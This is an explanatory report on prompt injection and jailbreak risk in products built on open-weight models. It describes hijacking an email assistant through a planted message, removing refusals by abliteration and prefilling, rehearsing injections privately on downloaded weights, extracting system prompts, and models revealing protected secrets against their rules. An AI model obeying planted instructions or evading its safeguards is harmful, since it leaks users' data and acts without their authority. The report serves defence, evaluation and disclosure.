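# Prompt injection and agent misuse in products built on open-weight models

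## What is an open-weight model, and how does an outsider attack a product built on one?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to instruct it. If the software only answers questions, the damage is a wrong or unwanted answer. Many products now also let the model send email, edit files or run programs, and an attacker can make the model do these things on someone else's account.

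Some developers publish their models' weights for others to download, so the organisation that builds a product is often not the one that trained the model, and the two may never have been in contact. This makes flaws harder to fix, because the people who discover a flaw, the people who could train it away and the people whose customers it endangers may all work in different places.

### Weights and open release

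A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given some text, the procedure uses the weights to estimate which token (a short word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, adds a token, and repeats. Training adjusts the weights until the model continues text in the way its developer wants. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, the weights capture what the model has learned. That includes its tendency to refuse some requests and obey others.

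The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files that anyone can download, run and change. A closed model's weights stay private, and customers use the model by sending text to a server and receiving text back.

An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists three main components of a model: training data, weights, and the code for preparing the data and training. An open-weight release includes only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the description of training data required by the Initiative's definition of open source. A company that builds on an open-weight model can therefore change its behaviour, but cannot examine the training data to find out why the model reacts to a planted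 instruction as it does.

Developers also cannot recall a released model, and people who download it can get around its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data they choose (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

Use of these models has grown quickly, though nobody measures it well. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed models, and half used both. Of the developers using open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Roughly 40% of everyone surveyed therefore ran an open model in production.

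Traffic figures show the trend more sharply. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to models, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) put the open-weight share of tokens at 36% in July 2026, up from 11% in April. According to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), the share had passed 70% by October. These figures cover only one company's customers, and open-weight models made up only 8.6% of spending in July because most of them are cheap. Vercel's July count also covers only four laboratories that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), and a gateway doesn't record requests to models that a company runs on its own machines. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". They seem reliable enough to show that the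 open-weight share is growing, but not to establish its exact level.

### From developer to user

Suppose a small software company sells an email assistant by subscription. To build it, the company downloaded an open-weight model and wrote software that connects the model to a customer's mailbox. Several parties now influence what the assistant does.

The model developer chose the training data, trained the model and published the weights. It can train and publish a better version, but it can't change the copy the company already has. That copy may be a derived model, which someone else made by training a released model further, merging it with another or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware.

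A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can host the model itself or rent access from a hosting provider, which runs the weights on its own servers. Whoever hosts the model decides which version runs and can filter its inputs and outputs. An outside host doesn't control what the product does with the model's output.

The integrator is the company that builds a product on a model it did not train. It has the most control over the finished assistant. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types. It also decides which software tools the model may use and whether the assistant must ask before sending a message. It can also fine-tune the model.

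The user connects a mailbox and grants permissions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the potential damage from a failure grows with the permissions a user has granted. The Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, says all these parties share responsibility for security. It also adds the suppliers of ready-made tools and harnesses to the chain. A harness is the software that runs the model in a loop and manages its access to tools, and an integrator may well have taken it from someone else.

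With a closed model, one company usually fills the first two roles: it trains the model and also runs it, or has a cloud partner do so, and can change it for every product at once. With an open-weight model, different parties fill these roles, and they don't share information well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar chain of cloud providers, developers and hosting platforms, and finds that they share little information, which makes it hard to tell which risks are the most likely or the most serious. The developer of the model behind the email assistant may not know that the product exists, because anyone can download the model without contacting the developer.

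### One request, step by step

The email assistant is an agent. The word has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum offers a usable one: an agent works towards a goal that a user has set, and it does so by means of external tools. A single request runs like this:

1. The integrator's software starts with the system prompt. It tells the model that it is an email assistant and lists the available tools: search the mailbox, read a message, write a draft, send.
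2. The user types a request, for instance to summarise the morning's mail and point out anything urgent.
3. The software joins the two texts into one sequence, using the model's chat template, a format with markers that show which part came from whom. The model reads the whole sequence.
4. The model cannot open a mailbox. All it can do is produce text. When that text has the form of a tool call, a structured request that the software recognises, the software executes it. In this case it fetches the unread messages.
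5. The software adds the messages to the end of the sequence as a tool result and runs the model again on everything so far. The model produces either another tool call or an answer for the user, and the loop continues until there is an answer.

An outsider's text enters at the fifth step. An outsider is an attacker who has no control over the product or its server and can only supply text that the product will read. If the product is an email assistant, anyone who knows the user's address can supply that text by sending a message. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender that contains hidden instructions for the assistant to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

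If the model follows those instructions, it calls the search tool and then the send tool. The software executes both calls because they have the same form as the ones the user wanted, and the user gave the assistant permission to search and send. Afterwards, the user may see only a summary of the morning's mail.

Prompt injection is possible because the design of current agents generally requires combining the developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input. Attackers exploit this lack of separation, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI systems.) Some model developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's and both outrank text returned by tools. A model trained this way tends to follow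 the hierarchy, but the software does not enforce it.

### Four terms, and who gets hurt

Writers on AI security use several terms for what can go wrong in a product like this one. The terms differ mainly in who the attacker is and who is harmed.

| Term | What happens | Who supplies the text | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user's message makes the model disobey the integrator's instructions | The user | Mostly the integrator |
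| Indirect prompt injection | The model follows instructions planted in outside content while it works for someone else | An outsider | Mostly the user |
| Jailbreak | A prompt makes the model give help that its developer trained it to refuse | The user, or whoever runs the model | Third parties, if someone acts on the help |
| Unsafe tool call | The model requests an action that does damage once the software executes it | An attacker, or nobody | Whoever the action affects |

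A subscriber who gets the email assistant to reveal its confidential system prompt has carried out a direct prompt injection. A subscriber who gets it to write a convincing fraudulent letter, against its training, has jailbroken it. The user is the attacker in both cases, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim and has only made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary. CAISI calls an indirect injection against an agent "agent hijacking".

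An attack is only one possible cause of an unsafe tool call. CAISI tested whether planted text could make an agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, or send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. But an assistant can also make an unsafe tool call with no attacker involved, for example by deleting unpaid invoices when its owner asked it to clear out old newsletters. The defences overlap, since a product that asks for confirmation before deleting anything gives its owner a chance to catch both attacks and mistakes.

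The terms also overlap in practice. A planted email may need to contain a jailbreak if the model would normally refuse the action it asks for. Some researchers also count getting around a model's content restrictions as prompt injection, which makes a jailbreak one variety of it. To interpret a claim that a model is "vulnerable to prompt injection", a reader therefore needs to know who the attacker was. This is clear in CAISI's test scenarios, each of which has a legitimate user task and an injection task that the agent encounters in the data while working. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

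### Where the terms come from

The direct form of prompt injection came first. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported to OpenAI that text submitted to its GPT-3 model could override the instructions of the application around it, a problem he called "command injection". That same month a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to a "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. The programmer Simon Willison independently came up with the same name and popularized it that September. In the standard example, text submitted to a translation service contains an order to write something else, and the model may obey the order instead of translating it. Willison later argued for keeping the term separate from "jailbreaking", because a jailbreak defeats a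 model's safeguards while an injection exploits the model's failure to tell the application's instructions from other text.

In the attacks described so far, the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by somebody else. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read web pages, on code-completion tools, and on their own test applications built on GPT-4. Instructions on a web page affected Bing Chat even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page.

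Greshake and colleagues sorted the ways an outsider's text can reach a product. An attacker can plant it where the product will fetch it, such as on a website, in a social media post or in a code repository. The attacker can also send it, with email as the paper's main example, or the victim can paste it in without noticing. The paper also identified a particular weakness in email assistants. Because they both read and send messages, a planted instruction could in principle make an assistant pass the same instruction on to the user's contacts. Products with that much freedom were only beginning to appear in early 2023, and some of the paper's scenarios were forecasts, but they now describe the conditions in which email agents ordinarily work in 2026.

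### Coordinated disclosure

The usual practice for reporting a flaw in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix it and publishes later, on a schedule both sides have agreed. A published flaw in conventional software often receives a CVE number, a public identifier for one vulnerability in a named product. Disclosure is simplest when one organisation is responsible for the whole product. In 2022, Preamble could easily decide whom to tell, because OpenAI both trained and ran GPT-3. A researcher who gets the email assistant to forward private mail has at least two parties to tell, the integrator and the model developer, and perhaps also a hosting provider and the maker of a derived model. Other companies may have built products on the same weights, and there may be no list of them.

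## Which weaknesses still matter when anyone can download the weights?

Before deciding whom to tell about a flaw, a researcher has to decide whether it matters. A flaw in a closed model usually does, because an attacker can reach the model only through the provider's servers and under the provider's rules. Someone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can already rewrite the system prompt, switch off the filters and retrain the model, so an attack that would matter against a closed model may give them no new abilities.

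Two questions help to sort out which weaknesses still matter:

1. Does the attacker already control the machine that runs the model?
2. Does the harm fall on someone else's data, money or authority?

Authority here means permission to act in someone's name, such as by sending email from their account. A weakness matters most when the attacker does not control the machine and the attack harms someone else.

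The first question about a flaw is who controls the model. Someone who gets a private copy to write malicious software may hurt a great many people, but they could also have removed the model's refusals altogether. The harm comes from the release of a capable model, so fixing one flaw in it would prevent very little.

Large companies already judge weaknesses in their own products by the harm they can do. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* gives its two highest ratings to prompt injections that let an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. The rating is "critical" if the victim need not click on anything and "important" if the victim must. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker. According to SecurityWeek, Google's bounty programme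 covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak data, while complaints about a model's output go through the product's reporting function. OpenAI accepts reports of text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent. These companies seldom need to ask who controls the system, since their customers never run the servers. With open-weight models, the answer often determines whether a weakness matters.

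### Sorting the weaknesses

| Weakness | Does the attacker control the machine? | Who stands to lose? | Does it still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a private copy | Yes | Nobody, beyond what the release already allows | Hardly |
| Jailbreak in another company's chatbot | No | Mostly the integrator | Somewhat, and more if the chatbot can reach records or money |
| Indirect prompt injection | No | The user | Yes |
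| Instruction-hierarchy failure | Depends on who exploits it | The integrator or the user | Yes, if outside text can outrank the user |
| Unsafe tool call | No, if planted text causes it | Whoever owns the account or files | Yes |
| Extraction of the system prompt | No | The integrator | Little by itself, but it helps to prepare other attacks |
| Control over the start of the reply | Usually | Nobody, unless a product hands over that control | Rarely |

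Jailbreaks matter little when people run their own copy of a model, because they can remove its safeguards directly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Public jailbreaks had only moderate success against it, but CAISI warned that the safeguards of any open-weight model "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist jailbreak prompts. One way is abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore describes its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

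Abliteration works well. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) put 179 plainly harmful requests to abliterated copies of three recent models, with five runs per request, and found success rates of 78%, 92% and 98%. Refusal training may still stop people who would not bother to find or make such a copy, but a newly discovered jailbreak adds little to what a determined operator can do.

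It is less clear how much a jailbreak matters in another company's chatbot, where the user does not control the machine. Chatbots built on open-weight models seem easy to jailbreak. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco tested eight open-weight models. Single prompts succeeded 13% of the time on average. Conversations over several turns succeeded 64% of the time, ranging from 26% for a small Gemma model to 93% for Mistral Large 2. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, and a language model judged the results. The tests also covered models without the filters an integrator might add, so the rates for a finished product could be much lower.

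If a user jailbreaks a chatbot that can only produce text, they get something that a private copy of the model would also have produced. This is still a significant convenience, since few individuals own data-centre processors like those CAISI used to run GLM-5.2. The integrator pays for the computing, and its name may be attached to the result. A jailbreak is more serious if the chatbot can look up other customers' orders or grant refunds, because the user then gains access that downloading the weights would not provide.

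The high multi-turn figures also apply to attackers who can keep talking to a chatbot and adjust each message to its last answer. A user can do this, but an outsider who plants an instruction in an email normally can't, because they aren't present when the model reads it.

Indirect prompt injection passes both parts of the test. The outsider who writes to the email assistant wants the contents of the mailbox, which downloading the weights does not provide. This weakness therefore still matters when the weights are public.

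Self-hosting is a reason to dismiss a jailbreak by the host, but not a prompt injection against the host. If a programmer runs an open-weight coding agent on a laptop and the agent reads an attacker's comment on a public code project, the programmer is the victim despite having full control of the machine. The attacker controls only the comment.

Several attacks can exploit a failure of the instruction hierarchy, and how much the failure matters depends on who exploits it. The operator of a private copy writes the system prompt and has no need to defeat it. If a subscriber persuades the email assistant to ignore the integrator's limits on topics, the integrator has a problem. If the model follows text returned by a tool instead of the user's request, an outsider can exploit the failure, and the user bears the harm.

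The harm from an unsafe tool call depends on whose account or files the tool can reach. An agent that mistakenly deletes its operator's own test files does limited damage and involves no outsider. The same call does much more harm when a planted instruction triggers it and the agent is working with a company's shared drive.

### The system prompt

A user who extracts a chatbot's system prompt learns something about the integrator but does not gain access to anyone's account. Microsoft states that extraction "is not considered to be a vulnerability". However, *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reconnaissance for later attacks, because a system prompt can reveal which tools a model has and when it makes exceptions to its rules.

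Their experiment is the main evidence that open-weight models reveal such information more readily. An automated agent questioned 41 commercially available models in various ways, with up to 20 attempts at each. By the study's measure, it succeeded with every one. It needed an average of 4.8 conversational turns for the 12 closed models, 2.4 for the 23 open-weight models, and 1.3 for six community fine-tunes of open models.

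The difference in turns seems to show that open-weight models describe themselves more freely, but it is weaker evidence about how well a finished product keeps its prompt confidential. The researchers did not have most of the real system prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful when a model's answers to different questions agreed closely enough, even though consistent answers can still be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one however the agent asked. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word, and 68% contained little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines. An open-weight model served through a general-purpose interface may also have no integrator's prompt to reveal, so its answers would describe only behavior learned in training.

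The results are more informative where the real prompt was available for comparison. For two coding assistants with published source code, the extracted text scored 0.87 and 0.67 for similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Zheng and colleagues also tried to protect a known prompt in four closed models. Telling the model not to reveal the prompt lowered the similarity score by 6% on average, while describing the known extraction methods to it in detail lowered the score by 18%.

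Integrators should probably assume that a determined user can learn the gist of their system prompt. That is tolerable if the prompt contains only instructions. If it also contains a password or a customer's details, extracting it exposes someone else's data and belongs in a different row of the table.

### Two hard cases

Whoever runs a model can write the first words of its reply and have the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling. Refusal training mostly affects how a reply begins, so a model given the start of a compliant answer often continues it. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 variants of prefilling on 50 open-weight models and got harmful answers from every model, often with success rates above 95%.

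Someone with a private copy of the model can use prefilling to bypass its refusals, but abliteration does that too. An attacker who can only send the model an email ordinarily cannot use prefilling, because the email arrives as a tool result and the model then writes its own reply from the beginning.

Some products give users more control than this. Several providers' APIs let the customer set the start of a reply, and an integrator could pass that option on to its own users. A user could then get past the model's refusals without controlling the machine it runs on. As with any chatbot jailbreak, the harm would fall mostly on the integrator. It would be worse if the product built the start of its replies from outside content, because an outsider could then control it too. An attack that is irrelevant to most products may matter a great deal in an unusual one, so for such products it is safer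 to check separately who can set each input, including the system prompt, the list of tools and the start of the reply.

Jailbreaks used inside injections are a more common problem. Willison (2024) is right to distinguish the two terms when the question is who gets hurt, but an attack can combine both techniques. If a planted instruction needs a jailbreak to get past a refusal, the attacker may be able to use one that somebody developed on a private copy of the model, even though it was pointless there.

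Some evidence suggests that prompt injections and jailbreaks share a cause. Willison describes research in which models, including the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, judged who had written a passage partly by its style. When the researchers reworded the attack text to look less like the format the model expected, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. They call the underlying problem "role confusion" and think it affects both kinds of attack.

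The two questions classify how an attacker uses a technique, so the same technique can belong in different rows of the table. Before dismissing a jailbreak as moot, a researcher should check whether it still works when placed somewhere an outsider can write, such as an email or a web page. If it does, people other than the operator can use it to attack the product.

### What public weights add

Indirect prompt injection affects closed models too, but public weights let an attacker download the model a product uses and test attacks on it privately until one works. Each attempt against a closed model passes through the provider's servers, where the provider may notice it, block the account or learn from it.

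OpenAI's own methods show how valuable it is to test an injection before using it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacking model receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions before revising the draft. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders, and it calls its access to the record an "asymmetric advantage" over them. It also expects its access to the model's internals to help keep it ahead. The developer of an open-weight model has neither advantage, because anyone with enough computing power can build the same loop with the same access to the model's reasoning and internals.

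Attackers seem to benefit from downloadable weights mainly because they can practice without limit, and less because they can inspect the weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two automatic ways of writing injections on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The tests ran in AgentDojo, an environment with simulated email, banking, travel booking and team chat. One method used the weights to calculate which changes to the text should help. The other had a second language model write and revise the text after seeing only how the target responded. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the method that used the weights succeeded in about 24% of trials and the other in about 45%. Random changes to the text worked roughly as well as the calculated ones.

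Repetition also helped against GPT-5, a much stronger target. A single injection succeeded less than 5% of the time. But when injections were prepared in four separate rounds and each was tried several times, at least one attempt succeeded in 30% of the combinations. An attacker who can run the unsuccessful rounds in private need only send the text that worked.

This rehearsal was not fully private, because the best results came from using GPT-5 to write the injections, and OpenAI could in principle have seen the requests. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them, success against Qwen3-4B fell from 45% to 11% for injections meant to work across many tasks, and GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write them. Attackers probably have less need for a provider's model now. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a later model than the GPT-5 that Hofer and colleagues used, and an attacker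 can run GLM-5.2 without any provider seeing the requests.

### Do rehearsed attacks carry over?

Practising an attack on a downloaded model is useful only if the attack also works on the copy inside the product. If the product uses the released model unchanged, the two copies have identical weights, and only the rest of the system differs. Many products use a derived model, and the attacker may have to practise on the model it was derived from.

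Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied that situation for jailbreaks. They fine-tuned eight released models on each of five ordinary kinds of material, such as programming exercises and school mathematics, and prepared jailbreaks without querying the fine-tuned model under attack. Their best method developed jailbreaks on the released parent and other fine-tuned versions of it. Its average success rate ranged from 63% to 89%, depending on the parent. Jailbreaks prepared on a model's own parent carried over better than those prepared on unrelated models.

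The likely explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal workings in place. For one model family, Tan and colleagues used only the parent's internal activity to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had never seen, with an accuracy of about 75%. They tested jailbreaks on older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for injections into current agents. Still, a model that a company has fine-tuned on its own documents may have kept the parent's weaknesses.

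Injections that work on one model also work on related models, though less often. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on other models. They succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three much larger Qwen models, compared with 48% to 61% on the original. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but reached 8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash for injections designed to cover many tasks. Rates for a random attack would be lower, because the test used only cases that had already succeeded on the small model. In Gray Swan's public attack competition, 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model also failed on every closed model.

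Other research gives less reason to expect attacks to fail across model families. *ObliInjection* (2025) reports that text tuned with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 87% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) also found that attacks prepared on the small GPT-5-nano could transfer to other models. The targeted agents still completed their users' ordinary tasks about as often as before, so the victims would have little cause for suspicion. The methods differ too much to say which result is more typical. There is fairly good evidence, though, that practising on the target model or a close relative is more dependable than practising on an unrelated model, and public weights make the target model available to attackers.

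### What defenders gain, and what attackers still lack

Defenders can download and test the same weights as attackers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than Z.ai's. It attacked the model with 31 published hijacking methods and an automated system that developed new attacks for it. An integrator can do the same before launch, with its own tools and system prompt in place. The tested version will not change unless the integrator or its hosting provider replaces it. Access to the weights can also help defenders build protections. Tan and colleagues built a protection against their own attack using the same internal signals that had guided it, and the protected models remained about as useful as before.

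This helps, but it does not fully restore the balance. An attacker needs only one injection that works, while a defender has to look for all of them and then get the weaknesses fixed. When OpenAI discovered an attack on its browser agent internally, it could retrain the agent and send the new version to every user. The integrator of an open-weight model may lack the staff to retrain it, and a flaw may persist in the developer's next version. OpenAI can also learn from attacks on its live service, whereas the developer of an open-weight model sees no traffic from copies that other companies host.

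The better argument for the defence is that the weights are only part of the product. An outsider may not know the system prompt, the tools, the filters or what the user will ask. They may not even know which model the product uses, and the wrong answers that Zheng and colleagues received suggest that asking the product is unreliable. An attacker who doesn't know the model has to practise on several substitutes, and *ObliInjection* found that using more of them improved the attack's results.

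How much an attacker's ignorance protects a product depends on what the attacker doesn't know. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, not knowing the user's request made almost no difference against Qwen3-4B. Injections written for many tasks succeeded as often as those written for a single known task. Against GPT-5, injections rehearsed only on email, banking and team chat never worked in the travel-booking tests. These experiments also assumed that the attacker knew the tool definitions and the prompt format, so they probably overstate how well an attacker who knows neither would do.

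Attackers cannot easily test their attacks against a product's filters from outside. If a planted email has no effect, the sender cannot tell whether a filter removed it, the model ignored it, or the user never asked for a summary.

But anyone who opens an account can get much of the missing information. A subscriber to the email assistant can ask it about its instructions, see which tools it uses and send test messages to their own mailbox. If the integrator took its harness from a public project, the tool definitions may be public too. Secrecy therefore protects a company's internal agent, which outsiders cannot try, much better than it protects a product on general sale. Unlike the rehearsal on a downloaded copy, however, experiments on a live account leave records in the integrator's systems that the integrator can check.

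## Why do models obey instructions hidden in the text they read?

An ordinary mail program displays a message without following any instructions in it. The email assistant also opens messages to show the user what they contain, but its model may follow instructions that a stranger wrote in them. This happens partly because of the form in which the model receives its input and partly because of what training has taught it to do with instructions.

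### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's mail. The assistant's software holds the system prompt, the user's request and the fetched emails as separate texts, and tracks where each one came from. The chat template then joins these texts and adds role markers, and a tokenizer turns the result into a list of tokens, which is all the model receives.

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a row of numbers that represents it. In a standard model, the embedding depends on the token and not on who wrote it, so "forward" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger's email contained it. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the later layers also process all these embeddings in the same way, so the model has information about the words' meaning and order but no built-in record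 of which words should take priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as every token having "the same architectural privilege".

The role markers are tokens too. During training, the model learns that text after a tool marker should usually be treated differently from text after a user marker, and this changes what it is likely to write next. But a marker doesn't block anything, because a language model has no equivalent of the permission check an operating system makes before a program opens a protected file.

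Markers also carry the information about rank in only a handful of tokens, so Wu and colleagues expect the markers' influence to fade in long inputs. Penman (2026) adds in *Semantic Overlays* that markers show only where a turn begins and ends. Everything between them is ordinary text, and nothing in that text distinguishes a genuine system notice from one that an attacker wrote into a web page.

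### Why a planted instruction gets a response

Before it is trained for conversation, a language model just continues text, so it might follow a question with another question. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions with good responses. One widely used collection, Alpaca, has about 52,000 examples in its cleaned version, each with a task, a reference answer, and often some text to work on. Carrying out the instruction is almost always correct in such examples, so training on them rewards compliance but gives the model little practice in telling an instruction it should follow from one that merely appears in the text.

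In Penman's set of 9,160 test items, each passage the model had to process also contained a harmless, unrelated instruction. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, followed that instruction 71.7% of the time. In AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, where the planted instructions call for actions against the user's interest, the same model was hijacked in 12.8% of cases. The two tests differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that a model that readily follows a harmless planted instruction won't necessarily follow a damaging one.

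Training a model never to follow instructions in lower-ranked text would prevent prompt injections, but it would also greatly damage the model's ability to follow instructions, according to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Agents often need to act on what they read. When a tool fails and its error message suggests a remedy, for example, a user would usually want the agent to try it. Agents will do so if no other instruction covers the matter, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026).

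### An order of authority

The instruction hierarchy is meant to keep this flexibility without giving every author's text the same authority. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They ranked the system prompt first, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool results.

A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction when it fits the purpose set by a higher-ranked one. If the system prompt sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. If the customer orders it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the order or refuse. By the same rule, the email assistant may use a meeting time from an email, but it shouldn't forward the inbox because an email tells it to.

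Developers rank the sources of instructions somewhat differently. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool output no authority by default, while Anthropic describes a similar ranking for Claude but does not apply it strictly. Developers are still training models to follow these rankings more reliably, and OpenAI has released a dataset for this purpose, *IH-Challenge* (2026).

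The hierarchy only helps if the integrator's software gives each text the right rank. Wallace and colleagues warn against the common habit of putting a task and the outside text it concerns into one message. If the email assistant's software pastes incoming mail into the user's message, any instruction planted in that mail gets the user's rank. Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would then give the planted instruction the same priority as the user's own request.

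### Mistaken source or broken rule

A model may obey a planted instruction because it misidentifies where the text came from, or it may identify the source correctly and comply anyway. The user sees the same result in both cases, such as a forwarded email.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide the best evidence for misjudgement in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the source of the term "role confusion". They built probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model assigns to a piece of text. To train the probes, they placed identical web text between different role markers, so that only the markers could account for any difference. They then placed the users' messages from 200 real conversations between tool markers, where a planted instruction would appear.

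Although the markers identified these messages as tool output, the probes gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that they were user text and no more than 20% that they were tool output, in all four open-weight models tested. The models seemed to judge the source of the text mainly by how it sounded.

How strongly a planted command registered as user text also predicted whether the attack would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The researchers conclude that models which resist injections mostly do so by recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why models with excellent benchmark scores still fail against people who keep trying new wordings.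 Their probes covered only models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may keep better track of who wrote what.

Models sometimes disobey an instruction even after apparently deciding correctly to follow it. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, a system instruction and a later user message that conflicted with it. When a model violated the system instruction, they looked in its written reasoning for where it went wrong. The model might have overlooked the system instruction, ranked the two instructions wrongly, or reached the right decision and then given an answer that contradicted it.

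Models failed at different points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, mostly misjudged which instructions took priority in tests that involved protected information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reasoned correctly and then broke the rule. In one example, the system prompt prohibited any mention of a secret code. The model's reasoning included this rule, but the model then revealed the code while restating its instructions in another form.

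A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Kariyappa and Suh told the open-weight Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and later had the user ask for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when there was one unrelated exchange in between, but never when there were eight. It could detect the conflict even when it didn't follow the English-only instruction. When they asked it directly whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly however long the conversation was.

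These results don't really contradict those of Ye and colleagues, who studied text that resembled another role's. Kariyappa and Suh mainly tested open disagreements between system and user, without disguising the source. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how it reached an answer, so it is uncertain how many failures involved a model recognizing that it shouldn't follow an instruction and following it anyway. The distinction still matters when choosing a fix, because clearer labels on outside text should help a model that mistakes a stranger's email for the user's request, but will do less for one that recognizes the email is from a stranger and still obeys it.

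### What OpenAI measured in gpt-oss

Few developers of open-weight models publish results on the instruction hierarchy in as much detail as OpenAI did for its two gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks messages in five levels, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Separate system and developer levels let a hosting provider set rules in the system message and an integrator add its own in the developer message. OpenAI trained the models on examples in which these messages conflict, teaching them to follow the higher-ranked one.

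In the hijacking test, the system message instructed the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user tried to make the model say it anyway. In the extraction test, a user tried to get the exact system prompt. In other tests, the model had to withhold a phrase or password that the developer message protected. OpenAI ran the same tests on o4-mini, one of its closed models.

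In October 2025, OpenAI repeated the tests on two derived models, which it had trained further to classify content according to a written policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the scores as the share of tests passed.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | safeguard-120b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
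| Hijacking by a user message | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 | 0.728 | 0.512 |
| System-prompt extraction | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.867 |
| Protecting a phrase (developer message) | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 | 0.789 | 0.439 |
| Protecting a password (developer message) | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 | 0.991 | 0.921 |

The smaller gpt-oss model failed more than a third of the hijacking tests, while o4-mini failed about one in twelve. Both gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini did, but users could override their system messages more easily. OpenAI concludes that developers who build on gpt-oss may be less able to stop a jailbreak by adding a rule to the system prompt than OpenAI is with o4-mini. It also notes that these developers can fine-tune the models to resist the attacks they encounter.

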